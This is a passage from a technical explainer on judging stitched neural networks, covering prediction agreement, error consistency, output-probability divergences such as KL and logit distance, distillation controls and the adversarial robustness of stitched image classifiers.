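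Assuming that mistakes are evenly spread overstates how far the networks agree beyond chance. Classifiers confuse cats with dogs far more often than with lorries, so unrelated networks will make the same mistakes more often than the formula allows for. The effect is small at high accuracy. In the example, c is 0.838, and it would rise only to 0.844 if unrelated networks always made the same mistake when both were wrong. For two networks with 60% accuracy, the same change would raise c from 0.38 to 0.52. Goel and colleagues mention a refinement that uses each network's actual rate of wrong predictions per class, which would remove much of the problem.

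### Confusion tables and collapsed networks

A confusion matrix shows what kinds of mistakes a hybrid makes, which a single score doesn't. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the images with that combination. If the receiving network often confuses fours with nines and the hybrid confuses fours with sevens, their matrices will differ.

Matching confusion matrices are weak evidence that two networks behave alike. Geirhos and colleagues object that these matrices pool over individual inputs and so lose crucial information. Suppose the receiving network calls 20 of 1,000 cats dogs, and the hybrid calls 20 other cats dogs. Both matrices show the same count for cats called dogs, even though the networks share none of those errors.

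A better table for this purpose has the receiving network's predictions in the rows and the hybrid's in the columns. It keeps the two predictions for each image together, and its diagonal adds up to the agreement. It can also distinguish a hybrid that predicts at random from one that has swapped the class names. Agreement may be near zero in both cases, but random predictions spread across the whole table, while swapped names produce one heavily filled cell in each row, off the diagonal.

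Recording how often each network gives its most frequent answer also helps detect a broken hybrid, which may predict one class for every image. With ten equally common classes, an accurate network predicts each class about 10% of the time. A hybrid that always predicts the same class has 10% accuracy, which is easy to notice. But if 90% of the test images belong to one class, a hybrid that always predicts that class scores 90% and agrees with any good receiving network on roughly 90% of images.

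Correcting for accuracy doesn't reliably catch this. If both networks predict the same single class for everything, they agree on every image, and κ and CAPA are both 1. Only the share of the most-predicted class, 100% for both networks, shows that the comparison is worthless. (A hybrid that did collapse onto one class comes up below, under robustness.)

### What to compare the scores with

Native agreement is how often the two original networks, the front network f and the receiving network g, give the same answer. It is the baseline for judging how often the hybrid agrees with g. If the hybrid and f each agree with g on 93% of images, the hybrid resembles g no more than f does.

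In the stitching plots of Athanasiadis and colleagues, native agreement is the right-hand end point. They use agreement probability, a per-input overlap of output probabilities defined in the next section, but the same reasoning applies. For similar networks, they expect a smooth transition from 100% at the left-hand end to the native level. A point well below both ends suggests that the join has lowered agreement, either because the representations don't fit or because training didn't find a good connector.

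Native agreement is a fair comparison only if f and the hybrid are about equally accurate. Suppose g scores 92%, f scores 85% and the hybrid scores 91% on ten classes. If their errors were unrelated, f would agree with g on about 78% of images and the hybrid would agree with g on about 84%. That gain of more than five points would come entirely from the hybrid's higher accuracy. Comparing κ or CAPA for the two pairs instead removes most of this effect.

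Same-layer self-stitching provides the upper reference point. Agreement could in theory reach 100%, but the practical ceiling is the level a trained connector reaches. Athanasiadis and colleagues inserted a connector into ViT-Base, a transformer that classifies images, and trained it to reproduce the network's own outputs. The connector did not learn the identity, even though that was the trivial solution, and they counted the check as failed. ResNet-18 trained on the same 100 ImageNet classes showed a milder version of the problem. If self-stitching reaches only 90% agreement, 88% is a good result for a hybrid of two different networks.

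Training on labels also lowers the practical ceiling on agreement for another reason, which is that every error the connector corrects becomes a disagreement with the network it is supposed to reproduce. Such training raised the accuracy of the self-stitched shape network of Smith and colleagues from 97.8% to 99.5%, so by the bounds above the hybrid and the original can agree on at most 98.3% of images.

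### Whose errors the stitched network makes

A hybrid contains parts of two networks, so it makes sense to compare its errors with both. Overall κ doesn't distinguish well between resemblance to f and resemblance to g, because the two networks usually share many errors and a hybrid that resembles one will also resemble the other. The informative images are those that one network gets right and the other gets wrong.

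If the hybrid repeats g's mistakes on images that f classifies correctly, its later layers are behaving much as they do in the intact g, even though the front layers carried enough information for f to answer correctly. This is good evidence of preserved behaviour, especially after label matching, which penalises these mistakes during training. Such agreement is less surprising after output matching, because the connector's training target included g's mistakes, but on new images it still shows that the imitation generalises.

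If the hybrid repeats f's mistakes on images that f misclassifies and g classifies correctly, the front layers have probably already placed those images among the wrong class, and the connector and later layers pass the error along. We should expect this pattern when a connector moves whole clusters of activations to wherever g_late gives the right label. At the last possible cut, label matching amounts to fitting a linear probe to f, so the hybrid's errors should closely match f's.

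If the hybrid's errors follow neither network, the connector has introduced something of its own. It may be badly trained, or it may have picked up a cue that neither network used, as in the self-stitched shape network. There, f and g are the same network, yet the hybrid is right on at least 1.7% of images that this network gets wrong.

No study seems to have reported a stitched network's error consistency with either the receiving or the front network. Athanasiadis and colleagues cite error consistency as a measure of functional similarity but score their hybrids by agreement probability, and Smith and colleagues score theirs by accuracy. Anyone who still has the predictions from these experiments could calculate κ without training anything.

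### Similar representations with different predictions

Low native agreement doesn't prove that two networks have different representations. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found a case where similarity in representations and similarity in predictions moved in opposite directions. They were testing the hypothesis that robust networks, which are trained to withstand small input changes chosen to cause errors, all end up much alike when trained on the same task.

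They compared up to seven architectures trained on ImageNet at each of five levels of robustness. For each pair of networks with the same level, they measured how similar the representations were just before the final classification layer, using four different measures. On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness by all four. Agreement between the networks' predictions on ordinary images fell. (On two smaller datasets, only one of the four measures rose reliably with robustness.)

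One possible explanation was that the representations matched well on average but poorly on the images where the predictions differed. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich checked this in the most robust ImageNet networks and found little sign of it. Three of the measures gave higher similarity for the images where the networks disagreed. The fourth, which compares each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks, gave lower similarity, but by less than one neighbour.

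They then removed the classification layers of these networks, kept the rest frozen, and trained a new linear classifier on each representation. The new classifiers agreed with one another more than the original ones did, and more than those of non-robust networks, except in pairs that included the new ResNet-18 classifier, which had low accuracy. They conclude that the differing predictions originate in the classification layer.

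The fall in agreement is less striking than it looks, because robust networks are also less accurate, which lowers the minimum possible agreement. An ordinary ResNet-50 and VGG-16 score 75.8% and 73.7%, so they must agree on at least 49% of images. The most robust versions score 62.8% and 56.8%, so the minimum drops to 20%. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich report that agreement rises with robustness when measured relative to the range that the accuracies allow, though they note that the minimum is unlikely to occur. The retraining result doesn't have this weakness, because the new classifiers agreed more than the originals despite being less accurate, which would normally lower agreement.

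Two networks with nearly the same representation may have low native agreement only because their classifiers draw the boundaries between classes differently. Stitching removes that difference because the hybrid uses g's classifier instead of f's, so the hybrid can agree with g much more than f does. In that case, the gain in agreement is evidence that f's representation can substitute for g's.

However, part of the gain may arise simply because the hybrid ends in g's layers, which carry over some of g's tendencies whatever network precedes them. Exceeding native agreement is therefore an easy test to pass. A stricter control would replace the front network with one known to rely on different cues, keep the same receiving layers, and check whether agreement drops.

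Agreement with g also depends on how researchers train the connector. At the last cut, where stitching amounts to a linear probe, g's decision boundaries no longer constrain the stitched network's predictions. Label matching then moves the predictions towards the true labels, while output matching moves them towards g's predictions.

Klabunde and colleagues say in their survey that different outputs imply different representations at some layer, unless the final classifier accounts for the difference. In a stitched network the classifier can't account for it, because h and g both end in g_late. If they give different answers for an image, g_late must have received different activations, which proves a mismatch at the cut, at least for that image. Agreement doesn't prove a match, because g_late gives the same answer for many different activations.

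### Agreement on the four test cases

Nobody has published agreement figures for the four test cases from Smith and colleagues, so the following analysis relies on inference from the cases' designs and reported accuracies.

The hybrid trained on shifted labels clearly fails, since it changes almost every answer. A table of one network's predictions against the other's would show the cause, with nearly every image one column away from the diagonal. To measure error consistency, a researcher has to score both networks against the same labels. If the researcher scored each network against the labels it was trained on, both would be right on almost everything, they might well miss the same untidy digits, and κ could be high.

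The colour-only hybrid also fails. It names the colour of every plain patch correctly, so it agrees with the receiving network only on the patches that the receiving network gets right. The receiving network never learned to name colours, so with ten equally common colours, agreement should be about 10%. But any hybrid that performs a task the receiving network never learned would fail in the same way, including one that an engineer built for that purpose.

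For clustered noise, agreement is undefined, because without an image the receiving network has no prediction of its own to compare with.

The colour network stitched into the shape network passes. The table compares this hybrid with the self-stitched control, and the accuracies alone determine the ranges.

| Hybrid | Accuracy of shape network | Accuracy of hybrid | Possible agreement | Possible error consistency |
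|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour network → shape network | 97.8% | 99.9% | 97.7–97.9% | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| Shape network → itself | 97.8% | 99.5% | 97.3–98.3% | −0.01 to 0.37 |

The mismatched hybrid agrees with the shape network on nearly 98% of images, and the control might do slightly better or slightly worse. Agreement between the two unstitched networks doesn't help, because Smith and colleagues report that the colour network scores over 98% on these images, so it must already agree with the shape network on at least 95.8% of them. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Smith and Marcu (2024) had concluded more generally from earlier experiments that two models can make the same predictions while representing very different information.

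Error consistency is more revealing. The shape network misses about 220 of every 10,000 images and the mismatched hybrid about 10, so the hybrid avoids nearly all of the shape network's errors, and its κ can't exceed 0.09. But the self-stitched control's κ is also limited, to at most 0.37, because its connector learned to use the background colour too. The low scores show that both connectors changed the receiving network's behaviour, but not which hybrid has a front network that ignores shape. Training a connector by output matching might obscure even this change, because it would reward the connector for reproducing the shape network's errors.

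## Divergence between the two networks' output probabilities

Agreement and error consistency use only the class that each network ranks first. A classifier also gives every other class a probability, and the probabilities show how confident it is and which wrong answers came close. If stitching preserves the receiving network's behaviour, the stitched network should reproduce these probabilities too.

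### Four measures and one example

Suppose an image could belong to any of three classes, and the receiving network g gives them probabilities of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). One stitched network, h₁, gives (0.65, 0.30, 0.05). Another, h₂, gives (0.70, 0.05, 0.25). Both stitched networks agree with g in predicting class 1, but h₁ is only slightly less confident than g, while h₂ swaps the probabilities of the other two classes.

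Cross-entropy to the receiving network's outputs is the quantity that output matching minimises:

CE(g, h) = −Σ g_c log h_c

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If h copies g exactly, cross-entropy falls to the entropy of g, which is 0.746 nats here, and not to zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts that minimum:

KL(g ‖ h) = CE(g, h) − CE(g, g) = Σ g_c log(g_c / h_c)

KL divergence is zero only if the two outputs are identical. Because g is frozen, the entropy of its outputs is constant, so minimising cross-entropy or KL leads to the same connector. KL is the better score because cross-entropy also rises with the entropy of g's outputs, which does not depend on the stitch.

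The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both outputs with their average, m = (g + h)/2:

JS(g, h) = ½ KL(g ‖ m) + ½ KL(h ‖ m)

It gives the same value whichever network comes first, and it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Agreement probability is an overlap, so higher is better:

agreement probability = g·h / max(g·g, h·h)

Here g·h is the sum of g_c h_c over the classes, which equals the chance that two labels drawn at random, one from each output, are the same. Athanasiadis and colleagues, who took the idea from Goel and colleagues, added the denominator so that confident predictions would not dominate the average. It ensures that identical outputs always score 1, whereas without it two outputs of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) would score only 0.34.

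| Output | Cross-entropy | KL(g ‖ h) | JS | Agreement probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g itself | 0.746 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ | 0.752 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.96 |
| h₂ | 1.068 | 0.322 | 0.073 | 0.93 |

For a whole test set, researchers calculate the measure for each image and take the average.

### What each measure is sensitive to

KL depends on ratios between probabilities. It is about 50 times larger for h₂ than for h₁, mainly because h₂ gives class 2 only a fifth of the probability that g does. A few images can also dominate the average KL. If g is split evenly between two classes and the hybrid gives one of them a probability of one in a million, that image has a KL of about 6.2 nats. If one image in a hundred were like this, the average would rise by ten times the KL of h₁. The same image has a JS of 0.22 and an agreement probability of 0.5, so neither of those averages would change much.

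Agreement probability depends mostly on the largest probabilities. In the example, class 1 contributes 0.49 of the 0.515 overlap between g and h₂, so swapping the other two classes lowers the score only slightly. The measure also doesn't correct for chance. A hybrid that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes scores 0.1 against a fully confident receiving network, and two networks that both spread it evenly score 1. Native agreement, measured in the same way, is therefore a necessary baseline.

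All four measures lose most of their sensitivity when the receiving network is very confident. If g gives (0.99, 0.009, 0.001) and the hybrid gives (0.99, 0.001, 0.009), the hybrid again reverses the order of the losing classes, but KL is only 0.018 nats and agreement probability is above 0.999. This is a practical problem for easy datasets such as MNIST, where most outputs are this confident.

A low divergence doesn't guarantee the same prediction either. If g gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the hybrid gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but the predicted class changes. Agreement is therefore worth reporting alongside a divergence.

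### Why finer outputs make a stricter test

Merging classes can hide a difference between two outputs but can't create one. Suppose classes 2 and 3 in the example are two breeds of dog, and we merge them into a single class, "dog". Then g and h₂ both give (0.70, 0.30), so h₂, which was the worse of the two hybrids, now matches g exactly, while h₁ gives (0.65, 0.35).

Almudévar and Ortega prove a general version of this for representations. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither contains any information about the label that the other lacks. Each label then has the same probability given either representation. The probability of a merged class is the sum of its members' probabilities, so it is also the same. Similarity on a task therefore implies similarity on any coarser task derived from it, but not the other way round. Representations that are similar for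 the finest task, reconstructing the whole input, are similar for every task that depends only on the input.

They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 broader ones. They gave the same trained networks new final layers for the 20 broad classes and stitched them for both tasks. Scores on the broad classes were at least as high as scores on the 100 fine ones, with rare exceptions near the top of the scale that they attribute to noise in training. These scores were relative accuracies, not divergences. Part of the gap would arise anyway, because random guessing is right 5% of the time with 20 classes and 1% with 100.

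Functional similarity is defined in both directions, so testing it fully requires two connectors, one from f to g and one from g to f. In comparisons between layers of many trained networks, the difference between the two directions was most often near zero but was large for a substantial minority of pairs. When the score is a divergence, evaluators should compare the f-to-g hybrid with g and the g-to-f hybrid with f, then report the worse result.

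This definition is linked to stitching only under strong assumptions. The receiving network's later layers must make the best possible use of their own representation, and the connectors must be able to approximate any function. No trained network is exactly optimal, and affine connectors can't approximate every function. For restricted connectors, Almudévar and Ortega instead assume that merging classes at the output of any permitted predictor gives another permitted predictor. All the results also concern exact equality, so they don't establish how much similarity remains when the match is only close.

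Almudévar and Ortega go further and claim that perfect stitching in both directions proves functional similarity. This is wrong in general, because in their proof they equate having the same amount of information about the label with having the same information. Suppose two networks each classify 90% of a two-class dataset correctly, make their errors independently, and always give their answer a probability of 0.9. If the representation at the cut is the answer itself, an identity connector gives each hybrid the same loss on the labels as its receiving network, so stitching is perfect in both directions. But the two networks disagree on 18% of inputs, and each representation contains information about the label that the other lacks. Comparing outputs reveals this difference, because the average KL divergence between hybrid and receiving network is 0.32 nats.

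Their practical score would not detect it either, because the score is the lower of the two relative accuracies, and both are 1 here. Their theory supports testing on finer outputs, but they have not yet applied it to output probabilities.

### Early results with output matching

In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues tested output matching on three convolutional architectures. They trained Tiny-10 (a simple ten-layer network) and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, and Inception V1 on a face dataset with 40 labels. They stitched together two networks of each architecture that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer, they reported relative accuracy and cross-entropy to the receiving network's outputs, averaged over ten runs.

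Output matching gave nearly perfect relative accuracy at most layers of ResNet-20. The lowest was still 80%, when the network was cut after its first convolutional layer. Output matching also avoided a collapse in accuracy on Tiny-10. Direct matching did much worse overall and failed badly at several layers, although it worked fairly well at many others.

For scale, Csiszárik and colleagues also measured cross-entropy with no connector, which averaged 6.99 nats on Tiny-10 and 4.69 on ResNet-20. A network that spread its probability evenly over the ten classes would score 2.30 whatever the receiving network's outputs were. The directly joined networks did worse than this because they confidently gave wrong answers. The figure for Inception V1 was 0.36, but it isn't comparable because the task is different. The researchers often reported relative accuracy because it is easier to interpret than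 cross-entropy.

The high correlation between output matching and label matching is reasonable evidence that both rank layers and pairs of networks in much the same order, but it doesn't show that both produce the same hybrid. The networks were also as alike as separately trained networks can be, and for such pairs, matching the labels is nearly the same goal as matching g's outputs.

The two objectives can give different results for other pairs of networks. Athanasiadis and colleagues found differences between them in ordinary stitching, and larger differences when they trained the connector on artificial images that the front network can't distinguish from real ones. Label matching uses only the front network's activations and the labels, so replacing the images changes little. Output matching also uses g's outputs on the artificial images, which may be quite different from its outputs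 on the originals.

### Judging a connector by its own training objective

After output matching, a low divergence from g may show only that training worked, just as high accuracy may after label matching. Some ways of making the test more independent are better than others.

The simplest check is to measure divergence on new images. This is essential and rules out memorisation, but new images of the same kind contain the same shortcuts. If background colour predicts g's answers in both the training and test images, a connector that relies on colour will pass this check. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that connectors trained by output matching do exploit such cues, even cues that neither original network had encountered.

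Switching to another measure of the outputs adds little, because cross-entropy, KL, JS and agreement probability all compare the same two lists of probabilities. A hybrid with a KL of zero also scores perfectly on the other three.

Changing the training objective is more useful. A connector trained on labels gets no reward for reproducing g's second choice. If the right answer is "cat", the label loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "dog" or "lorry". A low KL from g would then be evidence that the later layers are working as they did before. A high KL would be harder to interpret, because training on labels can also make the hybrid more confident than g. One remedy is to rescale the hybrid's class scores by a single constant, fitted on separate images, before calculating KL. Direct matching separates training from the KL test even more cleanly, because it never runs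 g_late during training.

Research on knowledge distillation suggests a further control. Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's output probabilities. Output matching uses the same kind of loss but trains only the connector. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished a student's fidelity (how closely it matches its teacher) from its accuracy on new data. They measured fidelity by top-class agreement and by the KL divergence from the teacher's outputs to the student's.

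They point out that a student may agree with its teacher only because both are accurate. To check for this, they trained another student in the same way from an independent teacher, then compared both students with the original teacher. In many cases, the independent teacher's student agreed with the original teacher nearly as often as its own student did.

The same control would work for stitching. A researcher could stitch f into g′, a copy of the receiving network g trained from a different random start, and train that connector to reproduce the outputs of g′. If this hybrid's outputs are as close to g's as those of the hybrid built from g itself, the low divergence reflects what accurate networks have in common and is little evidence of anything specific to g.

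### When imitation fails

In distillation, training on divergence often doesn't make divergence small, although the objection about training objectives assumes it does. Stanton and colleagues got over 99% agreement on new images with a small digit classifier and several hundred thousand training images. But with a larger network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the student had the same architecture as the teacher and so could in principle have copied it exactly.

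Lack of data was not the main reason the student failed to match its teacher. Even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the training set, the two agreed on only 95% of the images the student was trained on. In a simpler experiment with ResNet-20, increasing training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%. Starting the student close to the teacher's weights helped more. When its starting weights were a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random values, training reached nearly 100% agreement. With only 25% teacher weights, training settled on a poor solution.

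These percentages don't apply to stitching, because a connector has far fewer weights than a student network. But the same problem occurs in stitching, as the failed self-stitching of ViT-Base showed, so a high divergence after output matching doesn't prove that g can't use f's representation.

A student network that imitates its teacher more closely isn't always more accurate. Stanton and colleagues found that some students were more accurate than teachers with the same architecture, and that student accuracy fell as fidelity rose. When the teacher was a more accurate average of three networks, student accuracy rose with fidelity. The relationship can also depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that, on small datasets, the accuracy gained from distillation rises with agreement even when teacher and student share an architecture, though agreement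 never reached 100%.

### Which members of a class are ambiguous

The average divergence can be low even if the hybrid reproduces only g's typical output for each class. Suppose g gives half the cats in a test set 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the other half, which look more like dogs, 0.6 and 0.4. A hybrid that gives every cat 0.75 and 0.25 predicts the same class as g for all of them. Its average KL is only 0.063 nats, a fifth of the value for h₂. But its output contains no information about which cats g gives the higher "dog" probability.

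This suggests a stricter test, which is an inference from how the measures work and not an established method. For each class k, average g's outputs over the images in that class to get ḡₖ. Then calculate

within-class score = 1 − [average KL(g(x) ‖ h(x))] / [average KL(g(x) ‖ ḡₖ)]

The hybrid scores 1 if it reproduces g's output on every image and 0 if it does no better than repeating the class average, as in the cat example. A negative score means it does worse than that. A simpler version checks whether, within one class, the hybrid and g give the runner-up class more probability on the same images.

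This tests the cluster argument directly, because a connector that moves whole clusters can place the ten class averages correctly while an image's position within its cluster still depends on the front network. If f relies on colour and g on shape, images that are ambiguous for one need not be ambiguous for the other. In the colour-into-shape case, the shape network should be less confident about an untidy seven than a neat one, while the hybrid's confidence should depend more on how typical the background colour is. The within-class score should therefore be low even though agreement is nearly 98%. Nobody has reported this measurement, and the score might be higher if the colour network's early layers preserve enough information about shape.

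A good within-class score would not be conclusive, because almost any classifier will be uncertain about a blurred photograph. Like agreement, the score should therefore be compared with the scores of f on its own and of a hybrid whose front network is known to use different cues. The test also requires the confidence of the receiving network, g, to vary within a class, because if g gives every cat a probability of 0.999, there is almost no variation for the hybrid to match.

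### Similar outputs from different representations

Even very close outputs don't guarantee similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for a network's last representation, just before the class probabilities. In the networks they consider, each class has a vector, and an input's score for a class is the dot product of that vector with the input's representation. Earlier work showed that if two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map. This requires a condition called diversity, meaning that the input representations and the differences between class vectors both span the whole space.

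Nielsen and colleagues proved that this conclusion can fail when the probabilities are close in KL but not equal. In their construction, the first network's inputs form clusters, one around each class vector. A second network has the same clusters and class vectors in a different arrangement, so classes that were neighbours in the first network may be far apart in the second. Each input is still closest to its own class vector, so both networks predict the same class. Lengthening all the class vectors makes both networks more confident, and the differences between their probabilities for the other classes shrink towards zero. In their simulation, KL fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the representations didn't change. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linearly related, stayed at about 0.001.

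A similar rearrangement appeared in real training. Two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the networks' outputs were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats. The networks also had only two dimensions in their last representation, which leaves little room to arrange ten classes.

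In stitching, unlike in these pairs, h and g share their final layer, so they can't have different arrangements of class vectors. But their activations can still differ a lot when confidence is high, because moving an activation around far inside the region for "cat" barely changes the output. Typical image classifiers also fail the diversity condition, which requires more classes than dimensions. With ten classes and a 512-dimensional last representation, even identical outputs determine the activation in only nine directions. Language models satisfy the condition more easily because they have tens of thousands of possible tokens. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no corresponding theorem for cuts at earlier layers.

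In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) propose a different distance between outputs, the logit distance, which can provide the missing guarantee. For a single input, it is the straight-line distance between the two networks' lists of log probabilities, after subtracting each list's average over classes. For a dataset, it is the square root of the average squared distance. They prove that, under conditions like those above, a sufficiently small logit distance implies that the two networks' representations are close to linearly related.

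The logit distance from g is 0.19 for h₁ and 2.28 for h₂. For the confident pair described earlier, with 0.99 on the top class, the logit distance is 3.11, although KL was only 0.018. So the logit distance can reveal differences that barely affect KL when the networks are confident.

KL limits the logit distance if no probability falls below some minimum τ, but the limit is too loose to be useful. The squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times KL. If τ is 0.001 and KL is 0.01, this upper limit is about 1,900, while the actual squared distance for h₂ is 5.2. Nielsen and colleagues show that switching to JS does not remove the problem. In their distillation experiments on images, students trained to minimize KL could match the teacher's predictions and still lose features that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's representation. Students trained to minimize logit distance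 preserved those features better.

For a stitched network, the logit distance is a useful addition to KL when the question is about representations. It is less suitable for measuring behaviour, because it counts a change in probability from 0.000001 to 0.001 as heavily as a change from 0.001 to almost 1.

### Measures in recent stitching work

Language models are well suited to these measures because they output a probability for every possible next token, but studies that stitch them differ in what they compare. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) joins smaller and larger models of the same family with affine connectors, and reports cross-entropy on the actual next tokens in a collection of web text. This loss on true labels measures how well the hybrid predicts text, but not whether its predictions match the receiving model's.

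*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) maps one model's final activations to another's and scores the result by performance on classification and other tasks. The method works only in the last one or two layers, which the paper interprets as compatibility between outputs rather than evidence of shared reasoning. This interpretation is sensible because stitching at the last layer reveals little about the receiving network.

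*Representational Inertia* (2026) comes closest to the comparison recommended here. It joins a base language model to a fine-tuned version of it and measures the token-by-token KL divergence between the hybrid and each of its two parents. For one pair, the divergence from the base model fell from 1.35 to 0.16 between layers 8 and 30, while the divergence from the fine-tuned model rose from 0.40 to 2.12. Both distances are needed to tell which parent the hybrid resembles more. Behaviour also needs more than one measure. In some pairs, the hybrid had returned to the base model's behaviour, such as whether it refused a request, but a separate language model judged only about half of its responses to be closer to the base model's.

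Vision foundation models such as DINOv2 often have no fixed list of classes, so they have no class probabilities to compare. Mai and colleagues instead measure task accuracy and the distance between the hybrid's final features and the receiving model's. This distance is a stricter measure than agreement on any particular set of classes, because a classifier added later will use only some of the information in the features. Mai and colleagues also train some of their connectors to minimise this distance, so the objection about training objectives applies to it.

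In self-driving, the natural output to compare is an action. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, connect an updated perception network to a frozen driving policy. They define success as a small difference between the policy's actions with the old perception network and its actions with the new one. They train their connectors on activations or perception tasks, not on actions, so this difference would be a held-out criterion. However, their headline result is that the hybrid kept over 91% of the original driving score in the hardest setting. Like accuracy, this score can be similar for two policies that drive differently.

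Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, measures a hybrid against the receiving network's own range of performance. The setting is slightly different, because the networks are trained to share a common format and need no connector for each pair. The score is

recovery = (p_hybrid − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where each p is the probability of the correct answer, and the clean and corrupted values come from running the receiving network on an intact input and on a damaged one. A recovery of 1 means that the transferred activations are as useful as the network's own. The score becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted values are close, so Bagheri also reports the plain difference between transferring clean and corrupted activations.

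Recovery uses only the probability that each output gives the correct class. If class 1 is correct in the three-class example, h₂ has a recovery of exactly 1 because it gives class 1 the same probability as g. The recovery of h₁ is below 1, even though h₁ is far closer to g by KL.

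## Robustness of the stitched network

Agreement and divergence compare a stitched network with its receiving network on ordinary test images. Researchers usually train the connector on images of the same kind, so a good score doesn't show how the stitched network handles other kinds. A harder test is to alter the images slightly and check whether the stitched network loses more accuracy than the receiving network does.

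### Adversarial perturbations and robust accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a network give the wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, each colour value can usually change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and ε = 8/255. The attacker calculates which way to change each pixel to increase the network's loss, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats.

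Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Researchers can't test every perturbation, so they run a strong attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy. Ordinary image classifiers score about zero. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images, raises robust accuracy but usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

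If the front network's activations can stand in for the receiving network's, they should also do so when the image is slightly altered. A photograph of a cat may produce clear "cat" activations in both networks, while a perturbation disturbs only one of them. Plain accuracy can't reveal that difference, which is why robust accuracy is useful for judging a stitch.

### Robust and non-robust networks stitched together

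Balogh and Jelasity applied this test in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (2023), a year before their paper on direct matching. Their main experiments used four ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The two robust ones came from other research groups.

| Network | Plain accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust 1 | 84.59% | 56.66% |
| Robust 2 | 80.24% | 52.07% |
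| Non-robust 1 | 90.67% | 0% |
| Non-robust 2 | 93.66% | 0% |

They cut both networks after the same block of layers, at eight depths, and ran each experiment three times. They measured robust accuracy with a faster version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. This version runs two attacks of 20 steps each, and the full version gives figures only about one point lower for the two robust networks.

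They first trained the connector on the labels of unaltered images. Accuracy on unaltered images held up at every cut, whichever networks they paired. The hybrids scored between the two original networks or, when both were robust, sometimes above them. So by the usual standard, robust and non-robust networks are compatible at every cut.

Robust accuracy depended heavily on the order of the networks and the position of the cut. When a non-robust front network fed a robust receiving network, robust accuracy disappeared for cuts beyond the first few layers. With the order reversed, it remained for cuts near the output. Stitching two robust networks together also produced a fragile network when the cut was in the first half, although each network withstands perturbations on its own. A natural interpretation is that the two robust networks rely on incompatible features.

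### A robust network stitched to itself

Balogh and Jelasity tested that conclusion by stitching each robust network to itself. The two representations are then identical, so an identity connector would preserve both plain and robust accuracy.

When a network was stitched to itself, training did not turn the connector into the identity. At almost every cut, the stitched network was more accurate than the original on unaltered images, but its robustness could fall substantially. Stitching two different robust networks gave similar results. Starting the connector at the identity made little difference, so random initialization did not cause the loss of robustness.

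The likely reason is that images contain patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Adversarial training teaches a network to rely little on such patterns. A connector trained on unaltered images can improve its score by relying on them more, just as the connector in the self-stitched shape network of Smith and colleagues learned to use background colour. It can do this with few weights. Even at a layer with 512 channels, a 1×1 connector has only 262,656, whereas a ResNet-18 has about 11 million.

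Besides changing the connector, Balogh and Jelasity let the batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations throughout the network, update their running averages. In preliminary trials, freezing these layers gave practically identical performance but slowed training. The connector is therefore the most plausible cause.

Lost robustness, then, doesn't prove that two representations are incompatible. Balogh and Jelasity say in the same paper that a hybrid that does worse than both original networks most likely indicates incompatibility, unless training failed. This rule is reasonable only for properties that the connector was trained to preserve. The self-stitched network was less robust than the original, even though the representations matched perfectly and training worked as intended.

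A fair test compares each hybrid with a self-stitched control that has the same cut and training. A hybrid that joins a non-robust front network to a robust receiving network loses its robustness at early cuts, but so does a control made from one robust network when the cut is in the first half. The early loss is therefore weak evidence against the front network. Later cuts are more informative because the control keeps robustness there and the mixed hybrid does not.

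### Training the connector on adversarial examples

A connector can't be expected to preserve robustness if nothing in its training rewards it. Balogh and Jelasity therefore trained a second set of connectors adversarially. For each image x with label y, the quantity to minimise is

(1 − α) CE(y, h(x)) + α max CE(y, h(x + δ)), with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here α sets the share of training that uses perturbed images, and α = 0 gives ordinary label matching. A ten-step attack on the whole hybrid (front layers, connector and receiving layers) approximates the maximum, but training updates only the connector. The experiments used α = 1 (perturbed images only) and α = 0.5 (an equal mix).

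The table summarises what happened to robust accuracy under both kinds of training.

| Front → receiving | Connector trained on unaltered images | Connector trained adversarially |
|---|---|---|
| Robust → other robust | lost in the first half | kept at every cut |
| Robust → itself | lost in the first half | kept at every cut, with a slight shift towards plain accuracy |
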